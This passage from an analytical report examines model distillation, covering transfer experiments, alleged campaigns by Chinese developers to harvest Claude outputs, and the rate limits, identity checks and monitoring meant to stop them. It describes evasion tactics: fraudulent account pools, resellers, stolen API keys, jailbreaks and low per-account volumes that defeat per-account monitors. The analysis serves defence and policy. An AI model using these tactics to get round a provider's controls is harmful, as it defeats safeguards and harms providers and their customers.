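Short mathematics problems are a poor test of the work people now want from frontier models. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs programs, looks at the errors and revises, sometimes over hundreds of steps. *SWE-OPD* (2026) tested whether distillation transfers this kind of skill, using three versions of SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software projects. Distillation improved both student models, Qwen3.5-9B and the larger GLM-4.5-Air, on all three versions. In one experiment, GLM-4.5-Air learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from a different family, even though the two models split text into different tokens.

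In this method, the student attempted repairs and the teacher scored the tokens the student wrote. In a variant that used less compute, the teacher scored one batch of the untrained student's attempts only once, and the student still improved. A laboratory that held a joint project's weights could therefore learn a good deal from them in one session, without running the teacher throughout the student's training. A customer who receives only text, without the teacher's token scores, could not use the method. The work compares the students with their own starting points, so it shows that coding skill transfers but not how much the students would have gained from practice alone.

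Anthropic has run tests closer to the case of an outside customer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes how the company fine-tuned base models on transcripts of real Claude use and tested them on coding, cyber-offence and biology. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and uses them to produce a real improvement on such tests. When the company shortened the visible reasoning in the transcripts before training, the fine-tuned models' gains in coding and cyber-offence clearly fell, which implies that training on ordinary transcripts of agents at work does improve other agents. The results for biology were mixed. The commentary gives no scores, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but the threshold is informative because 10,000 transcripts is less than a thousandth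 of the 16 million exchanges the company counted from three Chinese developers.

Agents' transcripts are also valuable because few other sources have them. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considered Claude in early 2026 a more useful teacher of agent behaviour than earlier versions had been of anything, because no other model quite matched it. He expected the advantage to fade within months as rivals caught up, as they already had in mathematics.

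### When a better teacher stops helping

A project with a large lead would leak more, up to a point, because its model would have more to teach. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured how well each student predicted text. Better teachers at first produced better students, but past a certain point the students got worse because the teachers' predictions had become too complicated for them to learn.

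The same experiments bear on *S₀*. Distillation beat ordinary pre-training only while the student had limited data or computing power. Given enough of both, a student that learned from plain text did just as well. Distillation in this setting saved effort but didn't raise the limit on the student's capability, so the leak was largest for a developer with few resources and shrank as those resources grew. The students in these experiments matched the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, so the exact thresholds don't apply to a developer who buys text.

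Later work found a similar mismatch in reasoning. When Acikgoz and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one, the 4-billion-parameter student's score fell from 32.7% to 29.3%. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a 0.6-billion-parameter student got a more useful training signal from correct solutions in its own style than from a much larger model. A 1.7-billion-parameter student could benefit from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, at least on yes-or-no questions.

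Size was the obstacle in these cases, and making a teacher more skilled at the same size did help. Acikgoz and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter teacher extra reinforcement learning, which raised its score from 42% to about 57%. The student's best score then rose from 33.6% to 43.7%, and students still recovered about 60% of the distance to the teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, a 2026 study of models small enough to run on a phone, compared two teachers of equal size. A student that learned to summarise from a reasoning model beat the untuned model by 18.7 points, while one taught by an ordinary chat model gained 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

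A joint project should not assume that its models will be too capable for outside developers to distill. The failed attempts involved students with a few billion parameters or fewer, and the developers that governments worry about train models hundreds of times larger. These developers can also distill the teacher into a model of intermediate size, then distill that model into the student.

### What passes and what stays behind

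The imitation experiments of 2023 showed that answer formats pass to a student model with almost no effort. Reasoning habits pass nearly as easily if the student can see the reasoning, and students learn mostly from these intermediate steps. In *The Distillation Game*, Llama-3.2-3B reached only 3.4% on GSM8K when it trained on questions and answers without the steps, against more than 50% with them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3% by rewriting a teacher's reasoning while keeping its answers correct.

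Tool use, like reasoning habits, can be learned from outputs. Procedures such as deciding when to run the tests, or reading an error message before editing a file, recur in thousands of transcripts, and a student model can apply them to programs it has never seen.

Facts, by contrast, have to be learned one at a time. A student that has seen a teacher explain one rare disease knows nothing more about the next. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, which needs scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, it scored 33.8%, against R1's 71.5% and the 25% expected from blind guessing. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on GPQA. Both students had the same teacher, so the difference came largely from what their base models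 could store. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it takes to be distilled from larger ones, often do worse on knowledge recall too.

Distillation also transfers robustness poorly, meaning steady performance on problems unlike the collected ones. Compared with training on bare answers, the traces raised Llama-3.2-3B's score by about fifty points on school word problems but by only one to five points on the harder MATH test. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) trained students on one dataset of questions that require combining several facts and tested them on another of the same type. Some ways of writing the traces gave higher scores on the first dataset but lower scores on the second. A distiller who checks progress only on questions like those it collected could therefore choose the wrong data, and a government that relies on public benchmarks could overestimate how much capability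 has leaked.

### Students that overtake their teachers

A student model that only imitates its teacher will seldom outperform it, but most developers go beyond imitation. They can discard the teacher's wrong answers before training the student. They can then apply reinforcement learning with rewards based on a test suite or a known solution, which don't depend on the teacher's ability.

Acikgoz and colleagues trained one student first on the token scores of a 14-billion-parameter teacher and then by reinforcement learning. It reached 43.1%, one point above the teacher, with less than a third of the parameters. The margin was small, and it disappeared when the teacher received the same reinforcement learning and reached 57%.

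Evidence from commercial models is looser. Lambert, writing from memory in Interconnects, thinks that Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. In April 2026 a White House memorandum stated that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

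However, an outside model overtaking an American one is little evidence of how much capability leaked. If GLM 5.1 is better than an American model at some task, its lead can't have been copied from that model, and its developer may have built some of the rest independently too. Strong results are at least as good evidence of a high *S₀* as of a large leak.

Training on a teacher's outputs can make a capable student worse. The copy of Qwen3-4B that had reached 38.5% by practising alone was still slightly worse than the 14-billion-parameter teacher. When Acikgoz and colleagues then distilled the teacher into it, its score fell to 28.4%, even though it became steadily more like the teacher by the measure the training used. Lambert reports in Interconnects that researchers have often seen a teacher's data make a student unexpectedly worse. A competent developer would notice and go back to the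 earlier copy, losing some time and money but not the capability. Developers therefore need research skill to gain capability from a model's outputs.

### How far the first premise holds

US officials and firms say distillation contributes a great deal. In an advisory reported by CyberScoop, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency call it the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic says the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Neither statement includes a measurement of *S₀*.

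Sokhansanj argues that nobody knows how much distillation contributes, and notes that DeepSeek has one of China's strongest models although Anthropic counted only 150,000 exchanges from it, compared with 13 million from MiniMax. Lambert also expects that DeepSeek's exchanges had a negligible effect. Sokhansanj's comparison is incomplete, because Anthropic could count only the use of its own models, and OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling from its models too. But it shows that the number of exchanges is a bad proxy for the benefit. The better argument against the premise is that large-scale reinforcement learning plays a growing role, and a developer has to run it with its own model's attempts.

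Epoch AI has made the best attempt at an overall figure. It guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably less than tenfold, and far more for a narrow one. Its evidence is patchy and includes the R1 students and a public model, Olmo 3, that matched its rivals with a sixth of the training text, partly through distillation.

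The premise would hold even if the saving were much smaller, because it requires only that the outputs be worth training on. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. At the early 2025 price that Dennis and colleagues cite, 400 billion tokens of output and an equal amount of input would cost about $7 million. If those outputs halved a development bill of $100 million, they would save $50 million, about seven times their cost.

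The premise therefore holds for procedural skills whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics, programming, operating software and probably finding security flaws. It holds most strongly for a developer that has a good base model but hasn't yet learned to train the skill in question. It is weak for broad knowledge and for any skill the developer can already improve by practice. If a joint project were first to build an agent that could run laboratory experiments from start to finish, it would have a great deal to lose through its transcripts in the first months, and less once outsiders had their own working agents to train.

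## The allegations against DeepSeek and other developers

Almost all the evidence that outside developers distill closed models comes from the American companies that run those models and from the US government. When they accuse a developer of distillation, they usually claim or imply that it collected a model's outputs, trained its own model on them, and has a good model because of that training. A provider's logs can establish only that the developer collected outputs. The developer may not have trained on them, since its engineers may be using Claude to write ordinary software, or it may have trained on them and gained little.

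### OpenAI and DeepSeek

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which seemed to rival OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI told the Financial Times that month that it had seen some evidence of distillation, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke publicly of "substantial evidence", but neither published the evidence.

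OpenAI made more specific allegations in a February 2026 memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. In passages quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of American models automatically "for distillation", and got around OpenAI's restrictions by sending requests through third parties that hid the requests' origin. The quoted passages don't include the number of exchanges or link the outputs to a particular DeepSeek model.

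Scientific American reported that, during peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers said R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained text generated by other AI models, which is consistent with the statement about V3 that Stanford CRFM reproduces. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, couldn't be certain the denial was true but thought it plausible, because other laboratories had since got strong results with similar reinforcement learning. The denial is also more plausible because o1 kept its full reasoning hidden, leaving few traces to copy. However, it covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and leaves open whether DeepSeek used other kinds of answers, other companies' models, or either of these in later versions.

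### Anthropic's February report

Anthropic published the first detailed counts on 23 February 2026. The company does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had nevertheless obtained 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 700 per account, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many run by access resellers.

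MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about writing code and using software tools. The case against it is the most complete. Anthropic identified MiniMax from the requests' metadata and the infrastructure that sent them, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The volume, narrow subject matter and upcoming product launch are together hard to explain without distillation, although an ordinary customer might also upgrade quickly.

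Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, made through hundreds of accounts of different types. The requests covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Anthropic matched metadata from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says that in a later phase Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

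Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, under 1% of the total, and traced the accounts to specific researchers. The accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Some requests asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. Others asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks the answers were meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics, and it is hard to think of another reason to collect them in bulk.

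The 150,000 exchanges would have given DeepSeek too few of Claude's verdicts to train a general grader like the one it built for R1, for which it drew at least 264,000 from its own model. They would have been better suited to other purposes. Anthropic considers that an attack can succeed with 10,000 transcripts, and 150,000 is a tenth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3.

All these counts could be too high or too low. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. If Anthropic counted every exchange on such accounts, its figures include some unrelated requests. But they would miss accounts it never identified and saved conversations that a developer bought from somebody else. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation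 attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct collection.

Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic has published its conclusions and a description of its methods but not the logs. It says that industry partners who saw the same actors on their own platforms confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because in the same report it uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports, which it has long supported. A joint project would have the same difficulty with verification among its own members. If the operator accused a member state's laboratory of distillation, the other governments would presumably want to see the logs before ending the laboratory's access, and those logs would contain other customers' requests.

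### The April memo and the Alibaba letter

The US government made the same accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo to the heads of federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. According to PC Gamer, the memo says the government "has information indicating" deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China". The quoted passage does not include any evidence. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Kratsios also accused these entities of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, and of using jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) to extract the model's capabilities.

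In his memo, Kratsios called distillation a fragile foundation for building AI. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that foreign developers end up with similar but weaker models, which they sell more cheaply. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the memo's claims "pure slander". A scholar quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", were changing how Washington saw the competition with China.

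Anthropic made its largest allegation in a letter dated 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

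That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 per account. A person writing a program with Claude could send 26 requests in a day, so no single account would necessarily have looked suspicious. The campaign was also about 1.7 times as large as the three earlier ones together. Anthropic had already announced better detection and stricter checks on new accounts, but these measures did not prevent distillation on this scale.

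The public evidence linking the traffic to Alibaba is thinner than the evidence against MiniMax. Reuters reported whom Anthropic blamed and how many exchanges it counted, but not how Anthropic made the attribution. The table compares the allegations, with Alibaba's alleged targets taken from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

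| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests aimed at | Published grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting of politically sensitive questions | Data traced to individual researchers; shared payment methods |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Data matching senior staff's public profiles |
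| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, match with product plans |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks | None reported |

SCSP warns that these are the provider's own allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. The counts also cover different periods, so the developer with the largest count didn't necessarily distill the most overall.

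### Was Kimi K3 distilled from Claude Fable 5?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 early on 17 July 2026, Beijing time. It immediately became the first open model to top a public ranking of models for front-end programming, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Five days later, Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of large-scale covert distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that the alleged targets included Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a heist.

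Researchers objected that the officials had offered no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The most widely shared reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who noted that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had followed on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," Xian wrote sarcastically. Lambert also finds that K3's timeline does not fit the accusation.

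Xian's chronology omits the suspension of Fable 5 in June. The model launched on 9 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. It restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders therefore had about three days with the model in June and a little over two weeks in July before K3 appeared.

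At the pace Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, a distiller could have collected nearly two million exchanges in the three days before the suspension, and then had five weeks to train on them. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that a prepared developer could have started collecting at once. Fine-tuning is quick, and the s1 experiment needed only a thousand examples. Answers collected in July could have helped too, though Moonshot would have needed some of that time to test the finished model.

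A developer can't pre-train a frontier model and put it through long reinforcement learning in five weeks, so Moonshot must have built most of K3 before Fable 5 was public. Xian's joke is therefore a fair objection to the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable 5. Moonshot could still have used some Fable 5 answers in the last stage of training, although no published evidence shows that it did. It could also have trained K3 on answers from earlier Claude models, since Anthropic says Moonshot had sent them millions of requests.

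The company's official denial has the same gap. On 21 July, a day before Kratsios's post, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, responded to rumours about K3. According to 李, he denied that it was a distilled reproduction of existing models and attributed its improvement to original architecture. Moonshot says a new design makes K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, and Huang said that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, got as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as others would from 40 trillion. If those figures are right, these advances explain much of K3's strength, but they don't rule out distillation, because a laboratory with an excellent architecture can still fine-tune its model on Claude's answers.

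Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised K3 but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, according to 李. He objected instead that releasing such models openly reduces the return on frontier research. Because he works for a competing American company, Ball would have had good reason to blame distillation if that explanation were plausible.

### Six companies in one advisory

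On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation published the most detailed accusation yet, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and they list which models each company used.

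StepFun and Z.AI were new to the list of accused. StepFun allegedly used Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model's coding. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 and used them to develop step-by-step reasoning. The agencies also repeat the allegation that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but the entry on Moonshot gives no amount or dates.

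Parts of the advisory, such as MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours, restate what Anthropic had already published, so they don't count as independent confirmation. Other details would be hard to get from a provider's logs. For example, SecureWorld mentions the claims that StepFun organised its access around pools of employee accounts, and that developers used central systems to choose the cheapest route for each request. The agencies do not disclose their sources, but if they learned this from inside the companies' systems or from informants, they may know more than they have released.

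In their entry on DeepSeek, the agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled a dozen American models to train R1 and V3. But most of those models came out after the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek kept both names for updated versions, so release dates can show how many of the listed models could have been used to train the later versions.

| American model on the agencies' list | Public release | First DeepSeek version that could have learned from it |
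|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528 (28 May 2025), with six days to spare |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, with about two weeks to spare |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

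The list makes sense if "R1 and V3" covers everything up to V3.2, but then the period the agencies give can't be right, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. This may just be careless drafting, and it doesn't show that the collection never happened. The dates do matter for the original R1, the model that started the controversy. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list were available in time, and they did not write the kind of long reasoning traces R1 is known for. The agencies do not list o1.

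The agencies also name Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The dates would fit a later update, M2.1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, and GPT-3, a 2020 model from which Moonshot could have learned very little. It also includes Google's image generator twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. Somebody seems to have copied model names from traffic records or internal documents without checking what each model had contributed.

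Some of the conduct the agencies describe isn't distillation. They write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development. MiniMax also allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. That would be strange for ordinary programming help, but would make more sense for a developer gathering training examples in which the assistant should not call itself Claude.

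The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report did say that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on data. Buying the distilled data would have added little to the figure. At 2,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost about $5,400 at the early 2025 price, and doubling the published figure would have taken roughly 150 million exchanges. Producing equally good data without a teacher model would probably have cost DeepSeek much more, but the agencies don't estimate how much.

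The advisory's only claim about the Chinese state's role is that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. SecureWorld adds that the agencies present even this awareness as an inference, without direct evidence. The distinction matters to a joint project that promises access to countries in good standing, because a government that knew about its companies' campaigns without directing them might keep its promise not to train a forbidden model while those companies went on collecting answers from the project's models.

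### Beijing's answer

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since admitting to collecting answers would invite sanctions and a denial would invite the agencies to publish more.

The Chinese government responded on the developers' behalf. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the embassy in Washington, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said she had not read the reports, but attributed China's progress to its own strength in science and technology and to open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

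The commerce ministry gave the fullest reply. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

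The ministry called the allegations groundless, but it mostly made a different defence, that the conduct was normal. Distillation is indeed common, and American developers do learn from Chinese models. However, Chinese developers publish the weights of many of those models for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid the use they complain of. SCSP therefore treats authorisation as the key distinction. A company has good reason to feel wronged by unauthorised distillation, but authorisation does not affect how much a student model learns. The ministry did not explain what the thousands of accounts were for.

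### How much of the accusation stands up

The allegation that developers collected outputs from US models is well supported. OpenAI and Anthropic each drew on their own records and described much the same conduct, Google reported similar attempts on Gemini, and the intelligence agencies agree. Anthropic gave details that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax could have contradicted. Moonshot's staff replied about how K3 was developed but didn't deny that the company used Claude. The exact totals are less certain, as is Alibaba's responsibility for the largest campaign. The charge that Moonshot collected a significant amount from Fable 5 is based on statements by US officials.

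The developers probably trained on what they collected, but the public evidence is circumstantial. The main evidence is that the requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers in bulk, which people don't need when comparing Claude with their own model or using it at work. The case against MiniMax is the closest to proven because its traffic followed its product schedule. For K3 and Fable 5, the dates allow for some training, but no further evidence has come out. Stronger proof would have to come from a developer's training records or from traces of the teacher model in the student model.

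The evidence that distillation explains the strength of Chinese models is much weaker. The three agencies infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much a developer wanted the outputs, which is some evidence that it found them useful, but a company may pay for many things that add little to its product. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the benefit of any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

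The history of the gap between American and Chinese models does little to support the agencies' allegations. SCSP reproduces an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the best Chinese model was roughly 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind when R1 came out in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown again to about 9 points. The agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024, so most of the catching up came before the period they describe, and the gap grew during the first year of that period. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't be used to separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation, and the gap might have grown faster without the collected answers.

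K3 later scored 158 on the index and Fable 5 scored 163. Moonshot could not have come that close mainly by studying a model that had been available for less than three weeks. Older Claude models may have contributed more, but only Moonshot could settle this, by training K3's base model again without their outputs and comparing the results.

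## Rate limits, identity checks and traffic monitoring

The accused developers collected well over 150 million exchanges from Anthropic, which refuses to sell to them. This supports the argument's second premise, that outside developers can gather enough outputs whatever access controls a project uses. But it shows only that they got past the controls of a company competing for customers. A joint project could be stricter about who may query its model and how often.

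### How many accounts a distiller needs

A rate limit caps how many exchanges one account can make in a given time. A distiller who reaches the cap can open another account, so the cap mainly determines how many accounts a campaign takes:

accounts needed = exchanges wanted / (daily limit per account × days)

The campaign that Freifeld reported, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, averaged only about 26 exchanges a day per account over 45 days. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, 6,400 accounts could have collected the same 28.8 million exchanges in that time. A cap of ten a day would have required 64,000 accounts, but it would also have stopped most people from using Claude to write software.

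Some accounts were much busier than the average. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 each. With a daily cap of 100 exchanges per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to reach that peak. Other campaigns in the report made fewer exchanges per account. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, sent about 280 a day through each of its 273 accounts. Xiaomi sent about 13 a day per account, and Moonshot sent fewer than six when it was passing its own customers' questions to Claude.

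Even 860 requests a day is not unusual for software. An Alibaba account at the peak would have sent about 36 an hour if it ran day and night. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, analysed published logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. In one hour, about 3,000 accounts sent at least ten requests each, and nearly 900 of them sent between 31 and 2,000. The ten largest Chutes accounts sent more than three quarters of the traffic, so a cap low enough to hinder distillers would cut off most of the service's use unless it exempted the biggest customers.

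Closing accounts quickly limits distillation more than capping their request rates, because the "days" in the formula are the days an account survives. According to Anthropic's October figures, cited by Khilar, the company's classifiers often ban a distillation account within two hours of its joining a campaign. At 36 exchanges an hour, an account would yield 72 before the ban, so 28.8 million exchanges would take 400,000 accounts. A distiller would respond by sending requests faster, which a rate limit prevents, so each control makes the other more effective. However, the two-hour figure covers only the accounts the classifiers caught.

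### What an identity costs

A rate limit is effective only if identities are scarce. The table shows how much the accounts needed for 28.8 million exchanges would cost at three illustrative prices per working identity.

| Daily limit and account lifetime | Accounts needed | At $10 each | At $100 each | At $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exchanges, 45 days | 640 | $6,400 | $64,000 | $640,000 |
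| 100 exchanges, 45 days | 6,400 | $64,000 | $640,000 | $6.4 million |
| 100 exchanges, one day | 288,000 | $2.9 million | $28.8 million | $288 million |

For comparison, the answers themselves would cost about $1 million at early 2025 prices, assuming 2,000 tokens each. An account that needs only an email address and a payment card costs almost nothing, so the first two rows would hardly matter to a large company. If each identity cost $1,000 and each account lasted one day, the campaign would cost more than most developers could expect to save.

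Providers try to make distillation harder in several ways. A location check compares a user's network address and billing country with the list of countries the provider serves. It stops customers who are open about where they are, but an intermediary in a permitted country will pass. Payment checks can show that one card pays for many accounts, so the provider can treat them as one customer when applying a limit. An identity check requires a document that belongs to one person. Anthropic can require this check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't comply. In February, Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited most often.

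Identity checks do little to stop outside developers who have an easier way in. Anthropic reports that proxy services use stolen API keys, the codes that a customer's software sends to show which account it belongs to. The rightful owner of a stolen key may have passed every check, so a project that demanded passports but let its users' keys leak would still be easy for outsiders to access.

There is a little evidence that vetting users helps. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use, while developers were collecting millions of exchanges from its generally available models. But the distillers may have preferred the easier target, and Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

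### Resellers and shared subscriptions

When people use a model through an access reseller, the provider's identity checks apply to the reseller rather than to them. The provider sees the reseller's accounts, whose users may include a student, a software firm and a distiller. SCSP notes that finding a reseller doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling. Some may only want to use a model that isn't sold in their country.

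One reseller can also serve several developers. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, because an organisation can keep using its other accounts if they are banned one at a time.

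Some developers have become resellers themselves. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved the answers for training. Such requests look ordinary because they come from real users.

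Shared subscriptions also make it harder to tell who is using a model, though on a smaller scale. Flat monthly fees are based on one person using the account intermittently. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which made each exchange cheaper. The agencies advise providers to compare an account's usage with what its subscription would normally support. Honest small firms also share logins, so a mismatch can justify questioning the customer but not much more.

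### What monitoring looks for

Request volume is a poor guide, so monitoring has to look at how an account behaves. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) simulates an account in the middle of a distillation campaign, which makes about 130 requests a day, and an honest heavy user, who makes about 125. The distiller's requests arrive steadily, about three seconds apart, and their wording follows a template. The honest user sends requests in bursts and varies the wording. These values are simulation settings, not measurements, but they show which signals a provider could use when daily totals are similar.

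CyberInsider reports that the US agencies' list of warning signs includes new accounts that immediately reach their limits, automated activity around the clock, accounts shared across many network addresses, business-scale traffic on consumer plans, and coordination between accounts on different access routes. Coordination is the most useful sign for detecting a large campaign, because a distiller can keep each account's activity low but still needs all the accounts to serve one purpose, such as collecting solutions to programming problems.

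*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how well a provider can find groups of coordinated accounts from their questions alone. The study planted campaigns of 50 accounts in real chatbot traffic, with each account sending no more questions than a typical user. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught essentially none of the campaigns. A monitor that searched for groups of accounts whose topics shifted together caught campaigns built from mathematics and programming datasets in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, the groups flagged by a related monitor contained almost no ordinary accounts, but they included only 12% to 31% of the campaign accounts.

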